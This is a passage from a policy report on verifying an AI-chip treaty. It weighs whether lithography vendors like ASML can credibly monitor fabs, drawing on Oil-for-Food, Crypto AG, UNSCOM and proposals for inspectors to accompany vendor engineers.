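An American official could take this as a reason not to rely on Applied's word. The company knew where its machines were going and had a commercial interest in reading the rules to allow the shipments. Four months before the penalty, the select committee had accepted Applied's sales figures as accurate. Nothing suggests that those figures were wrong, but the committee's method couldn't have detected an error.

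The same official might decide that the penalty had made Applied more reliable, because the company would not want another. But Beijing could conclude that Applied, having just paid Washington a quarter of a billion dollars, has good reason to tell Washington what it wants to hear.

### Inspection for a fee in Iraq

The United Nations had mixed results when it hired private companies to monitor a state. Under the Oil-for-Food Programme, which ran from 1996 to 2003, Iraq could sell oil despite sanctions if the proceeds went into a UN-controlled account, which mainly paid for food, medicine and other civilian goods. Saybolt, a Dutch company, measured the oil as it left Iraq. From 1999 the Swiss company Cotecna confirmed that the goods had arrived, and suppliers needed that confirmation to be paid.

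The UN paid both companies out of Iraq's oil money, so Iraq bore the cost but could not withhold a fee to punish an unfavorable report. On paper, this is the arrangement reformers usually recommend.

In 2004 the UN appointed an independent inquiry under Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, to investigate corruption in the programme. The inquiry found that Iraq had collected about $1.8 billion in illicit payments involving more than 2,000 companies. About $229 million came from surcharges on oil and the rest from kickbacks on the goods Iraq bought.

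Most of this money moved through payments that the inspectors were not assigned to check. Saybolt measured how much oil went into a tanker, and Cotecna checked that a shipment had arrived. Neither was responsible for checking whether the buyer had also paid a surcharge into an Iraqi bank account, or whether a supplier had inflated its price to cover a kickback. An honest inspector with such a narrow task could have certified every transaction correctly while the fraud went on. Similarly, a vendor told to report only where scanners are might report accurately while a fab exceeded its limit.

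One case did involve the inspectors' own work. In 2001 the tanker *Essex* twice loaded extra oil, about 500,000 barrels in total, at Iraq's Gulf terminal after Saybolt had certified its cargo. The UN found out because the ship's captain wrote to it. Iraqi documents that US Senate investigators published in 2005 appeared to show payments of about $105,000 to a Saybolt inspector. If those documents are genuine, UN control of the company's fee did not prevent Iraq from bribing its inspector.

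Volcker's inquiry also criticised the way the UN chose its contractors. It found that the UN broke its own competitive bidding rules when it selected Saybolt in 1996. Cotecna had employed Kojo Annan, the son of Secretary-General Kofi Annan, and continued to pay him after it won the contract. The inquiry found insufficient evidence that the secretary-general had influenced the award, but concluded that Cotecna had tried to hide the continuing relationship and that the UN's brief internal review in 1999 was inadequate. It thought Cotecna would probably not have received its later contract renewals if the UN had investigated properly.

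None of this isolates the effect of the fee, because the inquiry didn't compare inspectors paid by the UN with inspectors paid by Iraq. Bad procurement, a narrow mandate and weak supervision could account for much of what went wrong. But Saybolt and Cotecna were in a much easier position than a toolmaker would be, because their business was inspection and they did not depend on selling Iraq billions of dollars' worth of machinery each year.

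### Changing who pays

Better evidence on payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had auditors assigned to some factories at random instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and independent teams repeated some of their measurements. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution.

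A treaty body could copy most of these reforms, including the repeat measurements, which may have contributed as much as the change in payment. The experiment tested the reforms together, so the effect of each one is unknown. Random assignment would be the hardest to copy, because only ASML really understands its scanners.

The larger problem is that the monitoring fee would be small compared with what a vendor earns from the fabs. Press reports put Cotecna's contract at about $10 million a year, and ASML's Chinese customers pay ASML roughly a thousand times as much. Paying the fee from a treaty fund would remove one source of dependence, but the vendor would still depend on its sales to the fabs. A fee large enough to rival those sales would create a new problem, because the vendor would then lose a great deal of money if the treaty ended.

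The parties could instead promise a fund to compensate a vendor for orders it lost after an accurate report. This would address the vendor's actual fear, which is losing business, but it might cost billions of euros. The fund would have to pay only after inspectors had confirmed the violation themselves, to keep a vendor from making accusations just to collect the money.

### A separate monitoring unit

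A vendor could also set up a monitoring unit with its own staff, budget and computers. The unit's engineers would not report to the sales department, and their pay would not depend on orders. The unit could keep its findings from the rest of the company, which would help protect customers' secrets.

Britain tried a version of this with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Oxfordshire that examined its products for security flaws on behalf of the British government. The staff were Huawei employees with British security clearance. From 2014 a board chaired by a senior British intelligence official oversaw the centre, and outside auditors checked its independence from the parent company every year. In 2018 and 2019 the board published serious criticisms of Huawei's engineering, based on the centre's work.

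The Huawei centre shows that a company can pay for a unit that embarrasses it, at least when a government vets the staff and controls the oversight. That gives some reason to think the commercial conflict can be managed, but much less reason to expect neutrality, since the centre served one government and a chip monitor would have to serve several rivals. The centre also examined Huawei's products, not its customers' conduct, so its findings didn't expose buyers to penalties.

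A monitoring unit inside ASML would still need the parent company's manuals, spare parts and software. Its engineers might hope to return to better jobs in the main company. The treaty body could reduce ASML's influence by hiring the unit's head and giving staff long contracts, but the more it did this, the more the unit would resemble the treaty body's own inspectorate with people on loan from ASML.

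### Liability for false reports

Penalties would affect the vendor's calculation directly. If a vendor gains $G$ by concealing a violation, faces a chance $p$ of discovery and would then pay a penalty $L$, concealment is a bad bet only when

$$pL > G$$

The Applied Materials penalty was twice the value of the sale. At a gross margin of about 50%, a fine of that size outweighs the profit only if the chance of discovery is above 25%. If the chance were only 10%, the fine would have to exceed five times the value of the sale. At the same 10% chance, a violation that put €500 million of profit at risk would require a penalty of more than €5 billion.

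No vendor would accept liability on that scale for a small inspection fee. A treaty body would do better to raise the chance of discovery by checking a random sample of reports and rewarding employees who expose false ones. The select committee recommends similar rewards for people who report breaches of export controls. The treaty body would have to pay the rewards itself, or an engineer might take the information to Washington instead.

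The penalties would also have to cover both missed violations and false accusations. Otherwise a vendor would report everything remotely suspicious if only missed violations were punished, or as little as possible if only false accusations were. An honest mistake should go unpunished, but telling a mistake from a lie requires showing what the engineer knew at the time. The treaty body could make this easier by asking for serial numbers and original logs instead of the engineer's conclusions.

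## How far governments have believed the vendors

Even if a treaty body paid a vendor properly and punished it for lying, the vendor's reports would be of little use unless governments believed them. ASML has recently had to answer suspicions from both sides. In November 2025, two journalists claimed in a book that the company had once offered to inform on its Chinese customers for the United States. By spring 2026, the US commerce secretary was asking whether one of ASML's EUV scanners had ended up in China.

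### The "eyes and ears" allegation

In *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world"), Baazil and Koc (2025) recount the struggle over ASML's exports, which they had covered for Bloomberg News. Morales summarises their most damaging claim in *ASML allegedly offered to spy on China for the US*.

In January 2023 the Dutch and American governments agreed to stop exports of DUV scanners to China from that September, with the ban taking full effect in January 2024. They also had a gentlemen's agreement that ASML would meanwhile ship only a limited number of machines already under contract. According to the book, ASML's chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, sold more than that. Prime Minister Mark Rutte told him that the company was entering dangerous territory and that the Americans wanted it to win back their trust. ASML then allegedly offered to give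 them information about its Chinese customers and to be their "eyes and ears" in China.

ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) calls any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf "not only factually incorrect but significantly misleading". It rejects in the same terms any claim that ASML knowingly broke an agreement with the Dutch, US or any other government. ASML also says it told the book's authors in writing before publication that the book contained highly inaccurate and damaging statements.

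Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between the two accounts. Baazil and Koc say they spoke to more than a hundred people in the governments and companies involved, whom they don't name, and never based an important revelation on one side's sources alone. ASML did not cooperate, though they found sources inside the company. This is a reasonable standard for journalism, but a reader still can't tell who described the offer or what they hoped to gain by it. A columnist in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips calls the story of the gentlemen's agreement thinly sourced. The columnist also claims that Koc once said privately that the US government had deliberately leaked him material for some earlier stories about ASML, but this is unverified too.

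ASML has firmly denied offering to act on a government's behalf, but a company can answer a government's questions without making such an offer, as ASML did when it gave the House Select Committee figures on its Chinese sales. ASML (2025) also told the Dutch television programme *Nieuwsuur* that suppliers cannot work out for themselves whether a Chinese chipmaker belongs under export controls, and that national security is a job for governments. But an informer wouldn't have to judge whether a chipmaker belongs under controls, because an intelligence agency could do so from the service records.

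Even if the story is false, it could damage ASML's standing in China, because a denial is weak evidence. Suppose a Chinese official thought there was a 30% chance that ASML had made the offer. A company that had made it would almost certainly deny it, say 95% of the time, and one that hadn't would always deny it. After hearing the denial, the official should still put the chance at about 29%.

Legal protection from compelled disclosure would not help much either, because the book describes a company that volunteered information. A treaty could forbid vendors to do this, but no one at a Shanghai fab could detect a conversation in Washington. The official's easiest precaution would be to limit what ASML's engineers can see, for instance by keeping logs off the remote connection. ASML would then know less about the fab, whether or not anyone at the company had ever offered to spy.

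### The dispute over EUV scanners in China

On 19 June 2026, Bloomberg's *Trump team questions ASML over fears banned EUV chip machine reached China* revealed that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML's leaders he was concerned that one of the company's EUV scanners might be in China. After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML had begun circulating a document in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China".

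The document counted 314 EUV scanners in operation and 26 decommissioned, with none in China. ASML said that it would notice automatically if a machine stopped, behaved abnormally or lost its connection, and that customers could not move one without its help. The company told American officials that it knew the exact location of all 340 scanners, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*

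ASML's denial did not satisfy US officials. Senior officials told Bloomberg anonymously they had evidence that ASML had shipped to China components that could be used in an EUV scanner and special equipment for transporting one. They said the evidence was too sensitive to show and would not say whether they had seen signs of a complete machine. The US government had voiced suspicions about EUV scanners in China before without producing evidence, as DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026) points out.

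ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". Both sides could be right about components, because "specially designed" is a technical term in export control that generally excludes parts also used in ordinary equipment. A vacuum pump, for example, might fit an EUV scanner without having been specially designed for one. The allegation about transport equipment is harder to explain this way. Bloomberg reports that ASML denied it too, but ASML's wording, read literally, covers equipment that goes into a scanner and not equipment for moving one.

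The Dutch government was the obvious candidate to check ASML's count, but it did not publicly do so. Its foreign ministry told Reuters that all equipment, components and technology explicitly covered by its rules need a licence, but licensing files show only what an exporter has declared. On 2 July Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told The Economist that his government was not investigating the allegation at that point. A day later, in *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026), foreign ministry officials preparing his answers to parliament described the Bloomberg article as passing on rumours (*geruchten*).

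In its answers to parliamentary questions, the Dutch government, which has the most direct legal power over ASML, neither vouched for the company's count nor disputed it. Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, wrote that the authorities act when they have reason to, and that they had none at present. He would not say whether the Americans had shared any evidence, and he declined to assess ASML's statement in public. He did agree that unproven allegations and foreign pressure should not steer Dutch export controls.

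No independent count appears to have followed. In late July, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues noted in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (2026) that nobody had yet made public any evidence for the accusation. By October, the argument over ASML had largely shifted to the MATCH Act and the older DUV scanners. Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of these scanners between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+.

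Some people suspected that DUV had been the real issue. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg complained that ASML had hurried to deliver DUV scanners before the Dutch controls began, which was legal, and that it put short-term profit ahead of national security. They also accused it of helping the Chinese chipmaker SwaySure withstand American rules. Lutnick had raised the EUV question at a meeting that also covered ASML's promises to invest in the United States. The Economist reports that some European officials and executives think Washington wants to push ASML to move more of its business there.

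The Americans may have doubted ASML's count, or they may have found it useful to seem to doubt it. A treaty body would have trouble telling which was true. Any government that wanted leverage over a vendor could dispute a correct report and say that its evidence against the report was secret.

### What a count of scanners could establish

Bloomberg described ASML as trying to prove a negative. That is usually hopeless, but it is easier for whole machines, because confirming the location of each of ASML's 340 EUV scanners would show whether any were in China. The scanners are also hard to hide, since each weighs about 180 tonnes and is roughly the size of a school bus. Baazil and Koc say that more than a hundred are in Taiwan.

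The check would have to cover almost every site, though. If one machine were missing, an inspector who visited 34 of the 340 sites at random would have a 10% chance of visiting the site where it should have been. Remote data could narrow the search if the inspector had reason to trust it. The 26 decommissioned scanners would be a sensible place to start, because they presumably no longer send any signal, so ASML would know their locations only from records, and because someone might have removed parts from them.

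ASML was also vouching for its own conduct. An EUV scanner in China would have meant that the company had either broken the law or lost track of a machine, so it had a strong motive to deny that one was there. If it had reported one missing, the Americans would probably have believed it at once. A vendor reporting how many wafers a customer had processed would have a less direct interest. But if a treaty body found a scanner in a secret fab, the scanner's maker would have to explain how it got there, and would again have a motive to say that its records were in order.

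### Parts, know-how and machines built by others

With components, ASML really would have to prove a negative. Gilli and colleagues say an EUV scanner has over 100,000 components, or roughly 700,000 counting the parts inside its subsystems, and these come from about 5,000 suppliers. The 340 machines together contain at least 34 million components, not counting spares. ASML says that inside customers' fabs, its own engineers handle the components it ships. This gives some assurance about ASML's shipments, but none about what a supplier sells to someone else.

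The Economist reports that many industry experts think it highly unlikely that a whole ASML scanner went to China. Some of them believe that related components could have got there, perhaps through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. People briefed on Lutnick's allegation described it as "unverified" yet "not unfounded", which might mean that components reached China, though the phrase is vague enough to fit many other possibilities.

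An inventory can't track what people know, either. In 2018 ASML won a US court case against a company called XTAL, which a jury found had misappropriated ASML's trade secrets in 2015. ASML (2019) blamed a handful of its own employees in Silicon Valley and rejected the suggestion that it was a victim of Chinese espionage. It said it had discovered the theft itself and gone to court in 2016. The discovery counts in favour of its internal security, but the information had already left the company.

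In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV scanner in China. According to The Economist's summary, they finished it in early 2025 and were testing it in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen, but it had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted it to make one by 2028, which most experts think is unrealistic. ASML says it cannot control where its former employees work, though they remain bound by confidentiality agreements.

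A scanner built in Shenzhen would not be among the 340, even if the count were accurate. Vendors' records may soon omit Chinese-built DUV scanners too. In July 2026 Reuters reported that a little-known state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, was leading an effort to mass-produce immersion DUV scanners in China. Gilli and colleagues say that only five were due for delivery in 2026 and consider the machines still in development.

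They also doubt that stolen parts or recruited engineers would get China to a working EUV production line soon. They think the hardest problem is making all the components work together without disturbing one another, and much of the knowledge this requires is unwritten and spread across many people and companies. A finished scanner would then need constant maintenance. ASML keeps about 10,000 support engineers in its customers' fabs, and each trains for close to a year before working on a machine unsupervised.

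The line would need other rare equipment too. Tokyo Electron has essentially the whole market for machines that coat wafers with EUV photoresist and develop it. Another Japanese company, Lasertec, sells nearly all the tools that use EUV light to inspect EUV masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern).

A treaty body could check ASML's claims independently by asking Tokyo Electron and Lasertec to account for everything they had sold. If all three companies could account for their sales, a secret EUV line in China would have to run on Chinese substitutes for their equipment. This cross-check would probably reassure Washington more than Beijing, because all three companies are from countries allied with the United States.

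### Chinese suspicion of foreign equipment

Chinese authorities have said openly that they distrust foreign chips. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying products from the American memory-chip maker Micron. It cited serious security problems but gave few details. In October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry body, alleged that Intel's processors contained a backdoor and called for a review of its products. In July 2025 the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips, devices and software to control them remotely.

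On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip designed for China to comply with American export limits. Washington had agreed only about two weeks earlier to let sales resume. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the chip and supply supporting documents. It pointed out that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and said that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

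Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoor that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The next day *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" Within a week, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded to both Washington and Beijing by arguing publicly that nobody should build backdoors or kill switches into chips, because hackers would exploit them.

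The regulator published no technical evidence when it issued the summons, and it may have had an ulterior motive, since Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Nvidia, like ASML a year later, was asked by a powerful government to rule out something nobody had shown to exist.

But the fear had some basis. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. That August, the press reported that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. A treaty body might ask for location checks much like those that alarmed the Chinese regulator, and a Chinese company would have to be sure that only the treaty body received the results.

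In May 2024, the press revealed that ASML could remotely disable the most advanced scanners in Taiwan if China invaded. According to Baazil and Koc's book, ASML employees told Dutch officials this was possible, and the governments involved have included it in their war simulations. A Taiwanese minister later confirmed that a kill switch existed, and Baazil and Koc suggest this was perhaps meant to deter Beijing.

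Beijing does not seem to have made a formal complaint to ASML comparable to the Nvidia summons. The reports were about EUV scanners, which China does not have. Still, a fab manager in Shanghai who read them would want to know whether ASML could also disable his DUV scanners remotely, and he would find it hard to test the company's assurance that it couldn't.

A Chinese fab could remove much of the risk by refusing the remote connection. But in 2026 ASML cited its ability to detect a disconnected EUV scanner as a reason for Washington to believe it. A permanent connection to the Netherlands gives the fab reason to worry. A link that sent data out but accepted no commands would suit both sides better, provided each could check that it worked that way.

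### Crypto AG

Even if there were a chip-tool maker from a neutral country, the history of Crypto AG suggests that its nationality would prove little about its neutrality. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines, which governments used to encode diplomatic and military messages. More than 100 countries bought its products, partly because Switzerland was neutral.

In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG and hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. The company then sold most of its customers weakened encryption machines, whose messages American and German codebreakers could read. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. In February 2020 *The Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF exposed the arrangement, drawing on the CIA's internal history.

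Most of Crypto AG's employees did not know who owned the company. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. Bühler had not been told about the ownership either, so he had nothing to confess. Crypto AG dismissed him after his release, and he began to voice his suspicions in public. The Swiss federal police investigated in the mid-1990s and did not confirm them.

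Yet a parliamentary inquiry reported in November 2020 that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company, and had later benefited from the weakened machines itself. The Swiss cabinet as a whole found out only in late 2019. Before then, someone who interviewed the company's staff and most Swiss ministers could have come away reassured.

Crypto AG's customers often kept buying even when they had grounds for suspicion. Argentina complained after the Falklands War in 1982 that someone had broken its codes, and a company representative persuaded it that the main machines were still secure. The Soviet Union and China never became customers because they suspected that the company had ties to the West. A Chinese official could fairly cite Crypto AG as a case in which China was right to distrust a seemingly neutral supplier.

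ASML would be much harder to own in secret because its shares trade in Amsterdam and New York. The Netherlands belongs to NATO, so no one assumes ASML is neutral. But an intelligence agency wouldn't have to own a vendor to read its monitoring data. It could recruit one engineer or find a weakness in the remote diagnosis software, and ASML's managers, unaware of this, would still sincerely deny any cooperation.

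## International inspectors accompanying vendor staff

Inspectors from the treaty body could accompany a vendor's engineers into the fab, in case an intelligence agency has recruited one of them without her managers knowing. While the engineers serviced a scanner, the inspectors would watch them and make some observations of their own, then report to the treaty body. Visits would then combine the engineers' knowledge of the machine with monitoring by people who don't work for the vendor.

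No treaty provides for international inspectors to accompany vendor staff on fab visits. Baker, Wasil et al., and Scher and Thiergart all discuss inspecting fabs, but none of them pair the inspectors with vendor staff. Scher comes closest, by proposing collaboration with makers of chip-design software. The procedure below is therefore a reconstruction, with rules borrowed from nuclear and chemical inspections.

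### Notice, approval and entry

Most of the nuclear rules come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the template for its agreements with states that have renounced nuclear weapons. The agency must give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection for plants with the most sensitive material, and a week's notice for most others. The notice includes the inspectors' names, the facility and the dates. The agency may also carry out some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling.

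An accompanied visit loses much of this surprise, because the fab decides when to call the engineer. A fab with something to hide could ask for service only in weeks when inspectors would find nothing. The vendor could tell a good customer which visits the inspectors planned to join, or fix the fault remotely so that there was no visit. The treaty body could reduce both risks by seeing the vendor's whole service calendar, including cancellations, and choosing visits from it at short notice. It would also need the right to inspect when no service was due.

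Urgent repairs are harder to handle. Vendors station engineers inside large fabs, so an engineer might reach a broken scanner within minutes, while an inspector might not arrive until the next day. The fab would lose production if it waited for the inspector. Cameras could record the repair instead. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on the other's footage.

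The host state would also have to accept the inspectors. Under the 1972 template, the IAEA's director general sends the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to answer. It can also object later to an inspector it has accepted. If it keeps refusing inspectors, the agency's Board of Governors can consider the matter. These rules closely follow the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961), a non-binding guide for negotiators.

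Under the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that widens the IAEA's access, a state is taken to have accepted an inspector if it doesn't object within three months. The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* lists this simpler procedure together with multiple-entry visas. Another useful rule, in the Chemical Weapons Convention, bars a state from removing an inspector from a team once it has received notice of the inspection.

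A government could still put forward an intelligence officer with an engineering degree as an inspector. The host could reject candidates who understood scanners and accept those who didn't. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced IAEA inspectors, as its agreement with the agency allowed. The agency said they made up about a third of the core group assigned to the country. On an accompanied visit, the host could refuse either the inspector or the vendor's engineer, who also needs a visa and, in China, permission to collect the data.

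The host may insist on escorts and choose the inspectors' route, but the escorts must not delay them. A fab could still gain time without appearing to obstruct anyone, because everyone has to change into a protective suit before entering a clean room. Half an hour might be enough to unload wafers or close a file. The inspectors should therefore note when they arrived at the gate and when they reached the scanner.

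Inspectors should also check the identity of the people they deal with. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount that the alleged scheme included non-working replica servers for inspectors to find and a defendant posing as an assistant from the site's law firm. They recommend that a company name its representatives in advance and that inspectors check credentials on arrival. The treaty body could likewise confirm the vendor engineer's identity with her employer.

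### At the scanner

An inspector first has to identify the scanner in front of her. Serial numbers can be copied, and in the alleged Super Micro scheme, replica servers had stickers with the serial numbers of the missing ones. For AI chips, Avellar and Grunewald would use serial numbers only as a first screen, then confirm each chip's identity while it is running, using a cryptographic key inside it. Older scanners may have no equivalent key, but they have many numbered parts. An inspector could compare the number on the main plate with those on the lens, wafer stages and laser, and with the vendor's delivery records.

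The inspector could also attach a numbered seal that shows if someone has removed it. The IAEA verified 25,000 such seals a year in 2019 and 2020, according to figures Baker cites. If the seal is intact but the laser has a new serial number, the vendor's engineer would have to explain whether the replacement was routine. The vendor could use that explanation to protect a customer or to hide a part it should not have supplied.

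Inspectors would not operate the machine. The IAEA's 1972 template forbids them to run a facility or direct its staff, so they have to ask the operator for anything they want done. They may watch the operator take measurements and calibrate instruments, and may obtain duplicate samples. On a scanner, this would mean asking the engineer to display the exposure counter and the error log, then watching her copy them.

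Everyone present could cheat at this stage. Fab staff could have edited the log before the visit, deceiving both the engineer and the inspector. The engineer could open an old file or reset a counter during a software update, and an inspector who had never serviced a scanner might not notice. The inspector could connect a device that did more than receive the log.

Independent measurements would make altered logs easier to detect. Suppose a scanner's wafer counter showed 400,000 in January and 490,000 90 days later, so the scanner had apparently processed 1,000 wafers a day. If it can expose 250 wafers an hour, its maximum is 6,000 a day, and the count implies it was busy about a sixth of the time. If the inspector's own meter on the power supply showed it working at full load two-thirds of the time, the discrepancy would need an explanation.

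There might be an innocent explanation, such as a long series of calibration runs, and the inspector would have to ask the engineer whether it was plausible. The table groups the questions by who could answer them.

| Question | What the inspector can establish alone | What she needs the vendor to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the registered scanner? | Whether plates, seals and photographs match | Whether replaced parts are legitimate |
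| Has it moved? | Whether the seals and floor position have changed | Whether calibration data suggest a move |
| Is it running? | Power use, and wafers going in and out | Whether an idle machine is really broken |
| How much has it done since the last visit? | The difference between two readings | Whether someone reset or altered the counter |
| Has the fab modified it? | Visible changes to the outside | Changes to software or internal parts |

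Inspectors could check some of the vendor's interpretations against other records. The laser in an immersion scanner records how many pulses it fires, and Cymer, the ASML subsidiary that makes many of these lasers, has sold service contracts priced by the pulse. Estimating the number of wafers from the pulse count still takes expertise, because some layers need more light than others. The treaty body could remove the fab's name from a log and ask a second engineer to read it, or hire people who used to service scanners. It could also give the vendor's engineers a log it had altered, to test whether they reported the change.

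Neither the inspector nor the engineer would normally know which chip the scanner was printing. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could examine a sample of chips midway through production. That might identify the chip, but it would also show the inspectors some of the design, which the fab's customer would want to keep secret.

### The signed record and disputes

Before anyone left, the inspectors, the engineer and the fab's representative would sign a record of the visit. The IAEA's template has no rule for a countersigned record, and the agency informs the state of its results and conclusions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspection team gives the host its preliminary findings in writing within 24 hours of finishing the inspection. The team leader signs them, and the host's representative countersigns only to show that he has taken note of them.

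A chip treaty could use the same limited kind of signature. The inspector could sign for what she saw, the engineer for her interpretation of the log, and the fab's representative for having received a copy. Requiring all the signatories to agree on everything would limit the record to what the least willing would accept. Each could add objections, and each side would keep a copy that the others could not alter. Because the engineer would be signing in front of a customer, she would also need a private way to correct her statement later.

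The signatures would not prevent collusion, because if the fab bribed both the engineer and the inspectors, the record would be consistent but false. The best protection is probably to send a different engineer and different inspectors on the next visit.

The host might reject the inspectors' findings. The IAEA's 1961 guide lets a state that disagrees with an inspectors' report send its own report to the Board. The IAEA's 1972 template adds arbitration. Each side names an arbitrator, and those two choose a third. Decisions require the agreement of two of the three and are binding.

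But a state can't use arbitration to contest a finding by the Board that the agency is unable to verify compliance. The Board can also demand urgent action without waiting for a dispute to end. Both rules would be useful when an engineer and an inspector disagreed about a log, because the treaty body could say, without deciding who had lied, that it was unable to verify the scanner's use. Its board would have to reach a decision, though, and the American and Chinese vetoes in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues could prevent that.

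If the fab keeps running during a dispute, it might overwrite the disputed log. The inspectors could seal a copy and ask for a second engineer. Scher and colleagues propose a stricter rule for AI chips. If the treaty body could not be sure how the chips were being used, their owners would have to switch them off, and inspectors or approved instruments would check that they stayed off. Under the same rule for scanners, a fab could lose much of its output over a misunderstanding. An early set of IAEA rules, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), did not let inspectors require a shutdown. The agency could ask a state to stop building or operating a plant only if the Board explicitly decided to allow it.

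### How many inspectors

Suppose 300 immersion scanners each received four accompanied visits a year, for a total of 1,200 visits. If a pair of inspectors could make 150 visits a year, the treaty body would need eight pairs, or 16 people. One inspector in each pair could watch the engineer while the other watched the machine and the fab's staff.

This is a modest number by nuclear standards. The IAEA made 2,900 inspections in the field in each of 2019 and 2020, according to Baker. A fab with 20 scanners would host a pair of inspectors 80 times a year, or 160 inspector-days if each visit took a day. That is more than the limit of about 50 inspector-days a year that the IAEA's template sets for routine inspections at a reactor, but less than the 450 or more it allows at a plant that handles plutonium or more highly enriched uranium.

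The Additional Protocol would be a poor legal model for visiting every scanner four times a year. Its Article 4, quoted in PNNL's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, bars the agency from "mechanistically or systematically" checking the extra information that states provide under the protocol. Such a schedule would be both mechanistic and systematic, so the older rules for routine inspections fit better.

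The estimate of 16 inspectors is sensitive to its assumptions. A pair that made 150 visits a year would visit about three scanners a week with hardly a break, which is realistic only if most visits are short and the scanners are close together. If each pair managed 75 visits, the treaty body would need 32 inspectors. The estimate also assumes 300 scanners, which is roughly the number of DUV machines that IO+ reports for Chinese fabs alone, so a treaty that also covered Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would need far more inspectors.

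Could the treaty body save money by choosing scanners at random? Baker gives a formula for AI chips that works for scanners too. If $M$ of $N$ machines are in violation, the number of random checks needed to find at least one of them with probability $p$ is about

$$n = \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-M/N)}$$

If 10 of 300 scanners were altered, 68 random checks would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Quarterly checks would require 272 visits a year, which two pairs of inspectors could manage. But if only one scanner were altered, inspectors would have to visit 270 different machines for the same chance. Both figures are correct only if inspectors always notice the alteration when they visit an altered scanner. Since even one or two scanners can make a large number of AI chips, sampling would save few visits unless other evidence narrowed the search.

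The larger problem is that engineers stationed at a fab might work on a scanner many times between two accompanied visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes inspections of fabs as possible today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The treaty body could seal the panels that give access to the counters, or watch the scanner with a laser curtain, a nuclear safeguards system that combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement around an object. Either would create extra work. With seals, for example, the vendor would have to call an inspector whenever it needed to open a sealed panel.

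Even if inspectors accompanied vendor staff on every visit, they would see only the scanners being serviced. They would also need the right to search the rest of the fab, as in Baker's scheme, or they could miss an undeclared scanner running in another room.

### UNSCOM and UNMOVIC

International inspectors can be compromised too. UNSCOM, the UN's disarmament commission in Iraq, borrowed most of its inspectors from governments, which kept paying them. It needed people who understood weapons programmes, and many had worked in one. It also relied on governments for intelligence about where to look.

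Reports in early 1999 that American intelligence had used UNSCOM for its own purposes destroyed much of what remained of the commission's reputation. UNSCOM used remote cameras to monitor sites such as missile-engine test stands. In March 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that some of the technicians who installed and maintained the cameras' relay system were American intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas in it to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM's leaders. American officials denied using the commission to undermine Saddam Hussein's government. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let UNSCOM return.

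The UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM in 1999 with UNMOVIC, first headed by Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat and former director general of the IAEA. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, paid from Iraqi oil revenue and forbidden to take instructions from any government. The commission recruited from a wider range of countries than UNSCOM had and trained its own staff. Blix also insisted that governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but should expect no information in return.

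UNMOVIC returned to Iraq in November 2002 and made 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. It found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and began supervising their destruction, but it found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. That conclusion was correct, but it did not persuade the United States, which invaded in March 2003. The reforms may have made the inspectors more independent, but they could not make a government accept an unwelcome finding or stop outsiders from eavesdropping. Blix later said he suspected the United States had bugged his office and home, though he had no proof.

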